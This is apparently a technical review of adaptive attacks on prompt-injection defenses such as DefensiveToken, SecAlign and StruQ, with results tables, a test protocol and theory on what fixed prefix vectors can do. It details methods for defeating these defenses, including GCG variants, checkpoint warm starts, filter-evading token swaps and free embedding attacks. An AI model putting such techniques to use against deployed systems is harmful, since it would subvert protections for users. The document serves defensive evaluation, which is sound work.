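This finding is about how GCG uses gradients, and other methods use them more effectively. The best algorithm that Claude developed in *Claudini* starts with a weighted blend of tokens at each position, which a gradient can change gradually, and slowly forces each blend toward a single token. It made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model with a later version of the SecAlign defense, print "Hacked" in all 50 test cases. The best earlier algorithm reached 82 percent, even after an automatic search for its best settings.

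### Attacking the model's attention

Pandya and colleagues suspected that GCG was also optimizing the wrong quantity, the probability of the target text, which is hard to increase when the model is far from obeying the planted order. They reasoned that an instruction-tuned model would follow the order if it attended to nothing else, so they built an attack that first draws the model's attention to the order.

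A model has many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see. For one head, the attack's loss is

1 − Σ Aⱼ,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the planted order and Aⱼ is the weight that the last position gives to token j. The full loss adds up the heads, giving more weight to those whose attention most affects the probability of the target, and ignores the least influential three quarters. The attack spends most of its rounds lowering this loss, then hands its best suffix to ordinary GCG for the rest.

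The next table compares it with ordinary GCG on two models that SecAlign's developers fine-tuned. Both attacks had 500 rounds and the same starting texts. The figures are attack success rates in percent, from 40 cases.

| Tokens to optimize | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: attention first | Mistral 7B: GCG | Mistral 7B: attention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
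| 30 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 35 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

SecAlign's developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) of about zero for GCG. On Mistral, the new objective alone raises the ASR from 32.5 to 75 percent. On Llama 3 with 20 tokens, it raises the number of successful cases from five to eight, which could be chance. The attack needs 25 tokens to reach 57.5 percent. The extra tokens go in front of the injected instruction, where the attacker previously had none, so their position may explain part of the improvement.

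Pandya and colleagues drew 50 cases, but ten were too large for their hardware, so the remaining 40 may lean toward short inputs.

AREA's vectors are meant to keep the last layer's attention on a written defensive sentence, so attention would be an obvious target in a test of the defense. An attacker who has the vectors could try to pull attention away from that sentence in every layer that matters.

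### Starting from a half-trained defense

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, kept GCG's objective and changed where the search begins. Fine-tuning moves a model from undefended to defended in many small steps, and developers can save a copy, or checkpoint, at each one. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, works through these copies:

1. Run GCG on the undefended model, where it almost always finds a working suffix.
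2. Use that suffix as the starting point against the next saved copy, which is only slightly more robust, and run GCG until the suffix works again.
3. Repeat this for each later copy, ending with the finished defense.

They fine-tuned three models with each defense, attacked about 100 saved copies of each, and tested 50 cases. To check whether extra computation alone explained the gain, they also ran ordinary GCG on the finished model for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used in total. The ASRs are in percent.

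| Defense | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 26 | 50 | 100 |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48 | 52 | 90 |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32 | 32 | 84 |

Extra steps noticeably helped ordinary GCG in only one of the six rows, StruQ on Llama 3. That gain is uncertain because an appendix gives 42 percent instead of 26 for the same 500-step test. Against SecAlign, ordinary GCG gained at most 6 points from the extra steps, while Checkpoint-GCG's ASR was 52 to 76 points higher than ordinary GCG's with the same number of steps. Other researchers' improved versions of GCG did little better, reaching at most 16 percent against SecAlign on Llama 3.

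The effect also occurs with an attack other than GCG and with targets other than the word "Hacked". The success rate of BEAST, a gradient-free attack, rose from 0 to 80 percent on 20 cases when it started from the saved copies. In another 20 cases, each with its own planted instruction and target, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80 percent of the time and ordinary GCG 15 percent.

#### Is the extra access fair?

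Checkpoint-GCG assumes an attacker who has the checkpoints saved during the defense's training and knows the complete prompt, including the user's request. Outsiders normally have neither, so the attack's 88 percent success rate is not a fair forecast of how often they would succeed.

The result is still fair evidence that suffixes that break the defense exist. The saved copies only help the tester find a suffix. Whether it works depends only on the finished model, and anyone who came across it could send it. SecAlign on Llama 3 was therefore breakable in at least 88 percent of those cases, and ordinary GCG's success rate was only 12 percent mostly because its search failed.

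Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues also tested the attack with less of this access. An attacker who has only the undefended and defended weights, both of which may be public, can average them in different proportions to create substitutes for the missing copies. With 51 such mixtures, the attack succeeded in 90 percent of 20 cases.

In another test, a single suffix optimized on ten requests to Llama 3 with SecAlign worked 63.9 percent of the time when sent unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defense. A suffix from ordinary GCG never worked. Transfer depended on the models being related, since suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen2 failed completely.

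A soft prompt makes this kind of audit cheaper. The five vectors for Llama 3.1 take up about 80 kilobytes, so a provider could save them after every training update, whereas a full copy of the model runs to many gigabytes. An outsider who has only the published vectors t could retrain a set with the same recipe, or could move in small steps from some harmless starting vectors t₀ to the real ones:

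tₛ = (1 − s) t₀ + s t, with s rising from 0 to 1.

This might not work. The model might produce nonsense for some of the intermediate vectors, and a retrained set would end at different vectors, so the attack would still have to jump from those to the published ones. Chen and colleagues don't report trying any of these warm starts on DefensiveToken, so their 24.6 percent attack success rate on Llama 3.1 could be lower than a better search would achieve, as with SecAlign.

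### One order in almost every test

Most of these tests inject the same instruction, to print "Hacked!". *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) objects that the original scores for StruQ and SecAlign rest mainly on that one phrase. A model may have learned to resist it without learning to ignore instructions in data generally.

They tested the released Llama 3 models with varied requests and planted tasks. One set of tests mixed seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and the other used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model completed the attacker's task. Against SecAlign, GCG scored 0.24 on the language tasks and 0.72 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 0 in the original report. Against StruQ, it scored 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.04.

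Jia and colleagues then adapted the attack. Both defenses mark the boundary between instruction and data with special tokens, which a filter removes from outside data. The adapted attack replaces them with ordinary tokens that have nearby embeddings and pass through the filter. GCG's scores on the two sets rose to 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign, and to 1.00 on both against StruQ.

The multiple-choice results probably overstate the problem somewhat. An attack counts as a success whenever the model gives the answer to the planted question, and if that answer is a single letter, a suffix can push the model toward the letter without making it read the question. The GCG scores also come from only 50 language cases and 25 multiple-choice cases. Still, the language tasks alone show that a score of zero on one phrase did not carry over to others.

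The same criticism applies to DefensiveToken, since Chen and colleagues ran GCG only with the "Hacked!" instruction. It's hard to guess which way this biases the result, because longer targets might lower the attack success rate, while instructions that look more like the user's own request might raise it.

Jia and colleagues also criticize the utility figures. StruQ's and SecAlign's developers found little loss when they compared their models' answers with those of an old reference model. But on tasks with known correct answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The soft prompt may do better because Chen and colleagues trained it on the model's own answers, but they too measured utility only with win rates.

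### A test protocol for soft prompts

These audits suggest that in a convincing adaptive test of a soft prompt, the tester should have the vectors and run every attack with them in place, except in the first step.

1. **Break the undefended model.** If the attack fails here, its failure on the defended model means nothing. This check also catches bugs. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues found that the original code for StruQ and SecAlign optimized suffixes for one prompt format and scored them in another, which probably lowered the ASR. When they repeated the 500-step attack on SecAlign, they got 6 percent on Llama 3 and 18 percent on Mistral, where the developers had reported 0 and 1. Passing the check isn't enough, however, since GCG broke undefended Llama 3 every time and still missed most of the suffixes that work against SecAlign.

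2. **Hide a known solution and see whether the attack finds it.** Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers by retraining the last layer so that every test image was sure to have an adversarial example within the limit. The attacks from 11 of 13 published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. For a soft prompt, a tester could borrow the GPT-2 method: feed the defended model many random suffixes, pick a rare first word that one of them produced, and make it the target. This only shows that the search works on outputs the defense wasn't trained to prevent, so the tester should also check whether it succeeds on cases that a warm start has already broken.

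3. **Raise the budget until the ASR stops rising.** Pandya and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets and with random starting texts. The budget includes rounds, restarts and the number of tokens, and a curve that is still climbing at the end gives only a lower limit. The strength of the attacking model belongs here too, if a language model writes the attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the measured robustness of the same defenders fell as the attacker got stronger.

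4. **Try several objectives.** Besides the probability of the target, the attack can optimize attention or the margin between the target's logit and its nearest rival's. The objective must also fit the task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that jailbreak attacks optimize for an agreeable opening such as "Sure", while an injection against a tool-using model needs a correctly formed tool call.

5. **Use warm starts.** Candidates include the vectors saved during training, persuasive hand-written injections, and suffixes that worked in other cases. Even the last of these, which needs no special access, raised GCG's ASR against SecAlign on Llama 3 from 6 to 16 percent.

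6. **Let the attack choose free vectors as an upper bound.** Every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best attack with free vectors is at least as good as the best text of the same length. If even this attack fails, the tester should suspect a bug or a useless gradient. If it succeeds where the text attack fails, the true ASR for text lies somewhere between the two. That gap may be wide. When the testers in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* attacked four models through images, whose pixels they could adjust almost continuously, they forced the toxic output they wanted every time.

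7. **Vary the orders, targets and requests.** The tests should include long targets and tool calls, and at least one suffix that has to work on requests the attacker hasn't seen. Longer suffixes can backfire here. In the SecAlign audit, a 20-token suffix optimized on ten requests worked on 75.3 percent of new ones, but a 30-token suffix worked on only 45.5 percent, probably because it fitted the ten too closely.

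Testers should also read the failed attempts. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, some of the language models asked to write attacks refused, and some returned a correctly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate would have credited the defense for these failures.

An adaptive attack that succeeds less often than a standard one is another reason to check whether the attack was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, a defense that works outside the model, and reports an ASR of 2.6 percent for a hand-written adaptive attack and 4.2 percent for the standard attack. The paper notes that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

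### How precise are the percentages?

Even a perfect attack would leave some statistical error, because testers run it on a sample of cases. If the measured ASR is p and there are n cases, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For DefensiveToken on Llama 3.1, with p = 0.246 and n = 208, the margin of error is 5.9 points, so the result is compatible with an ASR from about 19 to 30 percent. The ASR on Llama 3 was 37.5 percent, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Smaller tests have much wider margins, such as about 15 points for the 57.5 percent that Pandya and colleagues found in 40 cases.

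The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, since it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no success in 208 independent cases:

(1 − p)²⁰⁸ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.014.

Zero successes in 208 cases is still consistent with a true ASR of up to about 1.4 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound. The Wilson interval, which Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues use, is two-sided and gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent.

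A rate of 1.4 percent can matter when attempts take little effort. An attacker who plants the text in front of 50 users would have about an even chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases with no successes. At the 3 seconds per GCG step that Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues measured, running 500 steps on each of those cases would take 52 days on one data-center processor.

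These margins reflect only the uncertainty from which cases were chosen. They assume the same attack, the same planted instruction and the same trained vectors, and a second training run could produce vectors that hold up better or worse. They also don't account for a stronger search. SecAlign reported no successes for GCG on Llama 3, which on 208 cases would put the upper limit at 1.4 percent. Checkpoint-GCG then succeeded on 44 of 50 cases against a model trained with the same recipe.

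## What can a few fixed vectors change in a frozen model?

Transformers, the networks behind these models, limit what a short sequence of fixed vectors can do. Better training might produce a stronger set of vectors than those attacked in the tests described so far, but it can't remove this limit.

### Vectors that no later text can alter

In each layer, a transformer moves information between positions through attention heads. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at every position. To update position i, the head compares i's query with the keys, turns each comparison into a positive weight, and takes the weighted average of the values.

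In these causal models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A soft prompt t at the very front therefore has the same hidden states, keys and values in every layer, whatever text follows. An attacker can only influence how much later positions attend to the soft prompt.

Chen and colleagues put their five DefensiveTokens before the marker that opens the input. In a causal model, the tokens that follow attend to these vectors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the position works well because it lets the vectors "attend to all following tokens", which reverses the direction of attention.

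### A share of attention and a fixed direction

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived what such a prefix does to a single head. Say position i gives weight wⱼ to each ordinary token j, whose value is vⱼ. The weights add up to W, and without a prefix the head's output is

o = Σ wⱼvⱼ / W.

Now put one vector in front, with weight w_prefix and value v_prefix. The scores of the other tokens don't depend on it, so their weights stay the same and only the total grows. Writing a for the prefix's share of attention, w_prefix / (w_prefix + W), the new output is

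a · v_prefix + (1 − a) · o.

The prefix scales down the old output and adds a fixed direction. The input affects only how much of that direction the head adds.

For example, suppose an attention head gives a weight of 2 to the user's instruction and 6 to a planted order, and a developer adds a prefix that gets a weight of 24.

| Part of the input | Weight | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
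| Prefix | 24 | none | 75% |
| User's instruction | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Planted order | 6 | 75% | 18.75% |

The planted order and the instruction both lose most of their share of attention, but the instruction still gets only a third as much as the order. Fine-tuning can change this ratio because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. For example, it could raise the instruction's weight to 12 and leave the order's at 6.

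With five vectors, the added part is a mixture of five fixed directions, whose proportions can in principle vary with the input. Petrov and colleagues found that the mixture hardly varies in practice, since the prefixes they trained received attention in nearly constant proportions. They suspect that each vector has to both attract attention through its key and set a direction through its value.

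### Selecting a skill the model already has

Petrov and colleagues tested how this limit affects behavior using a transformer with one layer and one head, which they trained to sort ten digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0 percent because the head kept attending to the smallest digits first.

A prefix worked much better when the model had already learned the skill. Another small model learned four tasks without being told which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Prefixes trained for each task raised its accuracy to at least 90 percent. A prefix could also combine two skills. A 40-layer model that already knew how to sort and how to add one could, with a prefix, do both in sequence with 93 percent accuracy. But on an unfamiliar task, counting how often each digit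 occurs, a prefix reached only 1 percent accuracy.

In a 4-layer model, a small add-on to the weights learned the counting task with 92 percent accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values stayed at 0, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of trainable values.

These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to large ones. But the results fit how defenses behave. Chat models can already refuse requests, and they ignore some planted orders even without a defense, so a soft prompt only has to make these existing behaviors more reliable.

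Text prompts, like soft prompts, can't teach a model new skills, so Petrov and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks bring out abilities that safety training had only masked. A soft-prompt defense doesn't change the weights, so it also leaves those abilities in place for an attacker to use. The defender and the attacker are both trying to select among behaviors the frozen model already has, and the attacker adds their text last.

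An attacker's suffix may have an advantage over a defensive prefix because it comes last. The derivation for a single layer applies to added text in any position, but in deeper layers a suffix's hidden states depend on everything before it, including the defensive vectors. The prefix's hidden states can't depend on the attack that follows. Petrov and colleagues say their limits may not hold for suffixes made of text or soft prompts, and it is an open question whether such suffixes are more expressive than prefixes.

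### How later layers loosen the limit

The direction that a prefix adds in the first layer becomes part of the hidden states from which the second layer computes its queries and keys. It can therefore change the relative attention there. Leaving out the other parts of the network, as Petrov and colleagues do, let oᵢ be the first layer's old output at position i, aᵢ the prefix's share of attention there, and μ the prefix's value. If H is the matrix that the second layer uses to compare positions, the score that i gives to j becomes

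aᵢaⱼ μᵀHμ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ oᵢᵀHμ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) μᵀHoⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) oᵢᵀHoⱼ.

The last term is the old score, scaled down. The third term could help a defender because it depends on the content of token j, so it could lower the score of anything that looks like a planted order. Weights are exponentials of scores, so lowering the order's score by 1.8 would cut its weight from 6 to about 1. The instruction's weight would then go from a third of the order's to about twice it.

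Every comparison still uses the frozen H. Fine-tuning can add a term oᵢᵀ(ΔH)oⱼ, a new rule for how two pieces of content relate, but a prefix can't. Whether the model should obey a sentence depends on whether the user wrote it or it came from outside data. A soft prompt can use that distinction only if the frozen model already represents it in some form.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the single-layer limit doesn't explain why prefixes perform poorly on large models, since a prefix does change attention patterns in deep networks. That agrees with the formula above, but the evidence is thin. Their attention maps cover only the last layer and one example from each of two datasets. They also compared hidden states in layer 18 of a Qwen2.5 model with and without prefixes, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. The score fell from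 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.80 with 64, so longer prefixes changed the states more, but it doesn't measure attention directly.

They blame a different problem, the competition between the prefix and the input for the same attention. A long prefix can take most of the attention away from the input, and a long input reduces the prefix's share. In the example above, a document whose tokens add a weight of 160 would reduce that share from 75 to 12.5 percent. An attacker who controls a web page can weaken the prefix this way, since they can make the page as long as they like.

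The evidence on whether dilution weakens defenses is mixed. DefensiveTokens did worst on InjecAgent's long prompts with Qwen2.5, but held up on them with the other three models. Long harmless text before the request also barely weakened AREA, the defense against prompt leaking. A trained vector may attract so much attention that ordinary documents can't dilute it much. Wang and colleagues avoid this competition for attention by moving the prefix out of the attention average and adding its contribution separately. They tested this on classification, preference and mathematics tasks, not on attacks.

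### Can a prefix make a model compute anything?

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. Petrov and colleagues themselves designed a transformer in which one trained vector can specify any mapping from a one-token input to a one-token answer, whereas a single text token could select far fewer mappings. The vector has one number for each possible input, and the network uses that number to look up the answer. But this design requires weights built for the purpose, and filling in the vector requires the right answer to every input, which would make training unnecessary.

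*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) constructs soft prompts that make one attention layer with random rather than pretrained weights approximate any function from a broad class of smooth functions.

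Their construction makes attention imitate kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known values at nearby points. The soft prompt in effect supplies the known points, and attention does the averaging. This explains how fixed vectors can produce such varied behavior without changing the weights, and why many are needed, since a few known points can't describe a complicated function.

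*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a prompt length that suffices for an error of ε. It grows in proportion to

ε^(−p/(2β)),

where p is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smooth the function is. With β = 1, halving the error multiplies this length by 2^(p/2), which is 32 for 10 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ for 100. The paper also cites a 2024 result for a broader class of functions, where the exponent grows with the square of p. A single token embedding in Llama 3.1 has 4,096 dimensions. These are lengths that are sufficient, so shorter prompts may do for particular functions, but the theorems offer no reason to expect much from five vectors.

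Hsu and Lai also find a trade-off between the number of vectors, their size and the width of the network. Larger vectors might therefore partly make up for having fewer of them, though the theorem doesn't show that training would find such vectors. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) likewise notes that, for prefixes in general, proving that a good one exists doesn't mean it can be learned in practice.

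*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a universality theorem for text prompts too: a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Like the lookup table, this transformer is specially constructed, so the theorem doesn't apply to a given chat model. Anyone who took such theorems as evidence of what a defender can do in practice would have to credit the attacker with similar powers.

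### Does AREA re-anchor attention?

AREA's training rewards attention to a written defensive sentence, and Yang and colleagues say the trained vectors "re-anchor" the model's attention on that sentence. In a single layer, adding vectors doesn't change the ratio of attention between two other pieces of text, which might seem to rule this out.

In the first layer, the vectors can barely increase attention to the defensive sentence. They can only move it eight positions farther from the end of the input, which slightly alters the scores in models that encode distance. They can do more in later layers. The sentence comes before the vectors, so its keys and values stay the same, but the user's message and the position that produces the first output token come after them. The vectors can make the message's keys match the final query less well, or change that query so that it matches the sentence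 better. AREA trains on attention in the last layer, where both effects have built up, so what Yang and colleagues propose is possible.

It is less clear whether the trained vectors change how much the model attends to the defensive sentence, because the paper reports no attention measurements with them in place. When the attention term was left out of the loss, leakage rose, and the model sometimes refused at first and then complied later in the same answer. Leaving out the term that rewards the refusal phrase raised leakage slightly more. Untrained random vectors gave almost no protection, so the training matters. The attention term helps, but it could do so by changing the hidden states in a way that has little to do with attention. Measuring attention to the defensive sentence during attacks, with and without the vectors, would test this directly.

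The diagnosis behind AREA is also weaker than it sounds. Yang and colleagues found that the attacker's tokens match the model's queries only slightly better than the defensive tokens do, and argue that the softmax amplifies this into a large difference in attention. For texts of equal length, their formula for the ratio of attention is approximately

e^(μ_A − μ_D) · ρ_A/ρ_D,

where ρ is the fraction of tokens with a score of at least zero, μ is the average of those scores, and A and D stand for the attack and the defensive sentence. Their measurements for Llama 3.1 give a ratio of only 1.19, and those for Mistral give 1.64. The formula uses averages, so it misses the effect of a few very high scores, which could be what really decides the outcome.

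### One vector, five or twenty

If a soft prompt mainly selects an existing behavior, one vector might be enough. Chen and colleagues tested this on the "Hacked!" injections. The table gives the success rates of static attacks in percent, with win rates on ordinary requests in parentheses.

| Model | No vectors | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4 (26.5) | 1.0 (27.2) | 0.5 (27.0) | 0.5 (26.6) |
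| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 (29.1) | 0.5 (28.4) | 0.5 (28.5) | 0 (29.0) |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.6 (30.7) | 70.2 (29.4) | 4.8 (29.2) | 0.5 (28.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 (32.7) | 38.9 (33.7) | 1.0 (34.2) | 2.9 (31.9) |

One vector was enough for the two Llama models, but Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 needed more. The Llama models already ignored more of the injections without a defense, so the vectors may strengthen a skill that the models have to different degrees, although four models are too few to establish this.

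The last column differs in more than the number of vectors, because Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 for twenty vectors. At the old rate, 7.7 percent of attacks on Llama 3.1 got through with twenty vectors, a higher share than with one vector. The extra vectors may be harder to train as well as more powerful. *Prefix-Tuning* also reports a limit on useful length. Performance improved up to 200 positions for summarization but only up to 10 for turning tables into text, and then declined slightly.

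The position of the vectors mattered more than how many there were. When Chen and colleagues trained them at the end of Llama 3.1's input instead of the start, no attack succeeded, but the model was barely useful. Its win rate fell to 10.7 percent with one vector, 5.1 percent with five and 14.6 percent with twenty.

In theory, the vectors should work better at the end of the input, where they can draw on all of it. Placing them there did bring the attack success rate to zero, but this was worth little because the answers deteriorated. A language model computes its first output token from the hidden state at the last position. With the vectors at the end, that state starts from a trained vector instead of the marker that normally precedes an answer, which may explain the deterioration. The settings could also be the cause, since Chen and colleagues don't report choosing a separate learning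 rate for the end position.

### What the size of the vectors reveals

The trained vectors for Llama 3.1, whose absolute values add up to 4,332 on average, are more than a hundred times the size of real embeddings. Most of that size was there before training began, however. Chen and colleagues draw each starting number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average absolute value of such a number is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a vector of 4,096 of them has an expected total of

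4,096 × 0.80 ≈ 3,270.

Training therefore made the vectors only about a third larger. Their size confirms that they lie far from every real token, but we can't infer much from it about what they learned or whether they had to be so large.

A vector's protection comes from the direction that training finds, not from its size alone. At a learning rate of 0.01, which is too low to move a vector far from its random start, one huge vector left the attack success rate at 71.6 percent, about the same as with no vector. It hardly affected the win rate either.

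Chen and colleagues also tried starting from the embedding of a space character, which is small, and the resulting defense was somewhat worse but still useful. With one vector, 7.7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5 percent from a random start. With five vectors, the rates were 2.4 and 0.5 percent, a difference of four cases out of 208. With twenty, no attacks succeeded from either start, but the space start had a lower win rate, 25.9 percent compared with 29.0 percent.

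Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimizer has to enlarge small vectors before it can find a good solution. They don't give the final sizes of the vectors that started small, which would help test this. Another test would be to shrink the trained vectors to the size of real embeddings and see whether they still work. Earlier work on soft prompts found the opposite about starting points. In *Prefix-Tuning*, for instance, starting from real words worked much better than starting at random when training data were scarce. Chen and colleagues think their goal is more complex than the single tasks in that work and needs more room.

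### Fixed vectors and computed ones

The next table compares DDPO, which computes a new vector for each prompt, with the single fixed vector that Obidov and colleagues trained on the same data for the same middle layer. The figures are attack success rates, in percent, averaged over nine types of static jailbreak.

| Model | No defense | Fixed vector | Computed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
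| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Openchat 7B | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.0 |

The fixed vector clearly helped only one model and apparently harmed three. The comparison with no defense is rough because the no-defense percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of successes in 230 prompts, so Obidov and colleagues may have used a different number of prompts. The gap between the fixed and computed vectors is too large to be chance.

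Fixed vectors can still work. In the same study, DRO, which also uses fixed vectors, brought Vicuna's rate down to 16.2 percent. The computed vector also had far more capacity, since DDPO's network has about 4.2 million trainable numbers on Llama 3, while the fixed vector has 4,096. A fairer test would give both designs similar capacity, for example by training fixed vectors at many layers. Using more computed vectors made no consistent difference, and ten did about as well as one.

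Making the vector depend on the input still has a plausible advantage. A fixed vector has to let harmless requests through and stop harmful ones with the same keys and values, so it relies on the frozen model to respond differently to the two. DDPO's network can distinguish them itself and steer the model toward refusal only when needed. However, this also lets an attacker's text influence the defensive vector, which cannot happen with a fixed prefix.

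### Can a long enough prompt undo any prefix?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues give a more general argument against such defenses in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training can make the bad component's share, α, very small, but unless α is zero, an attacker can raise it by writing text that the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce.

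This is Bayes' rule. If every sentence of the attack is r times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, then after n sentences the odds of the bad component are

(α / (1 − α)) · rⁿ.

Suppose the bad component's starting share, α, is one in a million, and each sentence the attacker adds multiplies its odds by r = 2. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 27 the bad component's share is over 99 percent. The necessary length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so if the bad behavior were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

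A defensive prefix adds evidence for the good component. If it divides the odds by a thousand, the attacker again needs ten more sentences. In this model, a fixed prefix can lengthen the attack but never rule it out, because its contribution stays the same while the attacker can keep adding sentences.

The argument depends on several assumptions that one can dispute:

- **The model behaves like a mixture.** A network has one set of weights, and nothing guarantees that hostile text shifts its behavior as Bayes' rule would. A model could learn to refuse more firmly as suspicious text accumulates.
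- **The bad component exists.** Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. This doesn't mean that they contain a component that would produce the harmful answer readily once the attacker had given enough evidence for it.
- **Each sentence keeps adding evidence.** If later sentences repeat what earlier ones conveyed, r falls toward 1 and the odds stop rising.
- **The attacker can find and send the text.** The theorem says that a suitable prompt exists, not how to search for it, and the prompt may be longer than the model's input limit.

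*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first assumption. It explains how networks trained on many tasks come to behave like Bayesian predictors, with a prompt acting as evidence about the current task. This account also implies that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. For example, no amount of evidence can bring out a behavior to which the model gives zero prior probability.

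This picture fits soft prompts less well than text. A vector a hundred times the size of any real embedding never occurred in training, so it isn't obvious how it would count as evidence for either component. Its effect might be much stronger than that of any written warning. The prediction could be tested by measuring how the success rate of optimized attacks changes with the length of the attacker's text while the vectors are in place. GCG succeeded more often against the fine-tuning defense SecAlign as it was given more tokens to work with, but Chen and colleagues don't report comparable measurements for DefensiveTokens.

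## What if the attacker can also supply continuous inputs?

The designer of a soft-prompt defense can choose any vector, while a text attacker has to choose tokens. Someone who can write embeddings doesn't have that handicap. They minimize

−log p(target | [t; x; a])

over the vectors in a, just as the developer minimized −log p(y | [t; x]) over the vectors in t. Both can follow the gradient in small steps, without GCG's trial swaps. The attacker also still moves second.

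The single-head attention example shows one way this could hurt the defense. In that example, the prefix had a weight of 24 and received 75 percent of the attention, and a text attacker could dilute it only with a long document. A single free vector whose key matches the head's queries well might have a weight of 288, which would reduce the prefix's share to 7.5 percent.

### Who can send vectors?

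A jailbreaker who runs an open model does not need to attack the soft prompt. They can leave it out and face only the refusals that the developer trained into the model's weights.

Prompt injection is different because the person running the model is the victim. An honest user keeps the defensive vectors in place even on a home computer, and the attacker controls only a web page or an email, which the tokenizer turns into ordinary tokens. DefensiveToken is therefore still useful on open models. In prompt leaking, the secret is on the developer's server, so a private copy of the model can help the attacker prepare an attack but doesn't let them read the secret.

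A hosted service that accepts only text limits the attacker to tokens. A server is exposed if it puts the soft prompt t in front of the input and also accepts embeddings, though vLLM operators can leave that option off. Image input, the other continuous channel, is harder to disable because many users want it.

### One recipe for a protective and a harmful prompt

In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a protective soft prompt and a harmful one with the same method, called opposite prompt optimization. They had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. A model without safety training answered each instruction three times: with a written safety prompt, with a written prompt asking for harmful behavior, and with neither. This produced 600 instruction-answer pairs, and ChatGPT labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance.

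For harmful instructions, the two losses are mirror images, averaged over the tokens of the example answers:

- **Protective prompt:** −log p(refusal) − log(1 − p(compliance))
- **Harmful prompt:** −log p(compliance) − log(1 − p(refusal))

Both losses also contain the same third term, which rewards the usual answers to harmless instructions. Anyone who knows how to train the protective prompt can therefore train the harmful one by swapping two labels. Training takes less than three minutes per model.

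Zhao and colleagues wanted the harmful prompt for defense. For every output token, they run the model once with each soft prompt and combine the two sets of logits as

z_protective − 0.5 · z_harmful,

which penalizes tokens that the harmful prompt favors. Over seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless answers rose from 71.4 percent with a written safety prompt to 92.4 percent, at the price of running the model twice.

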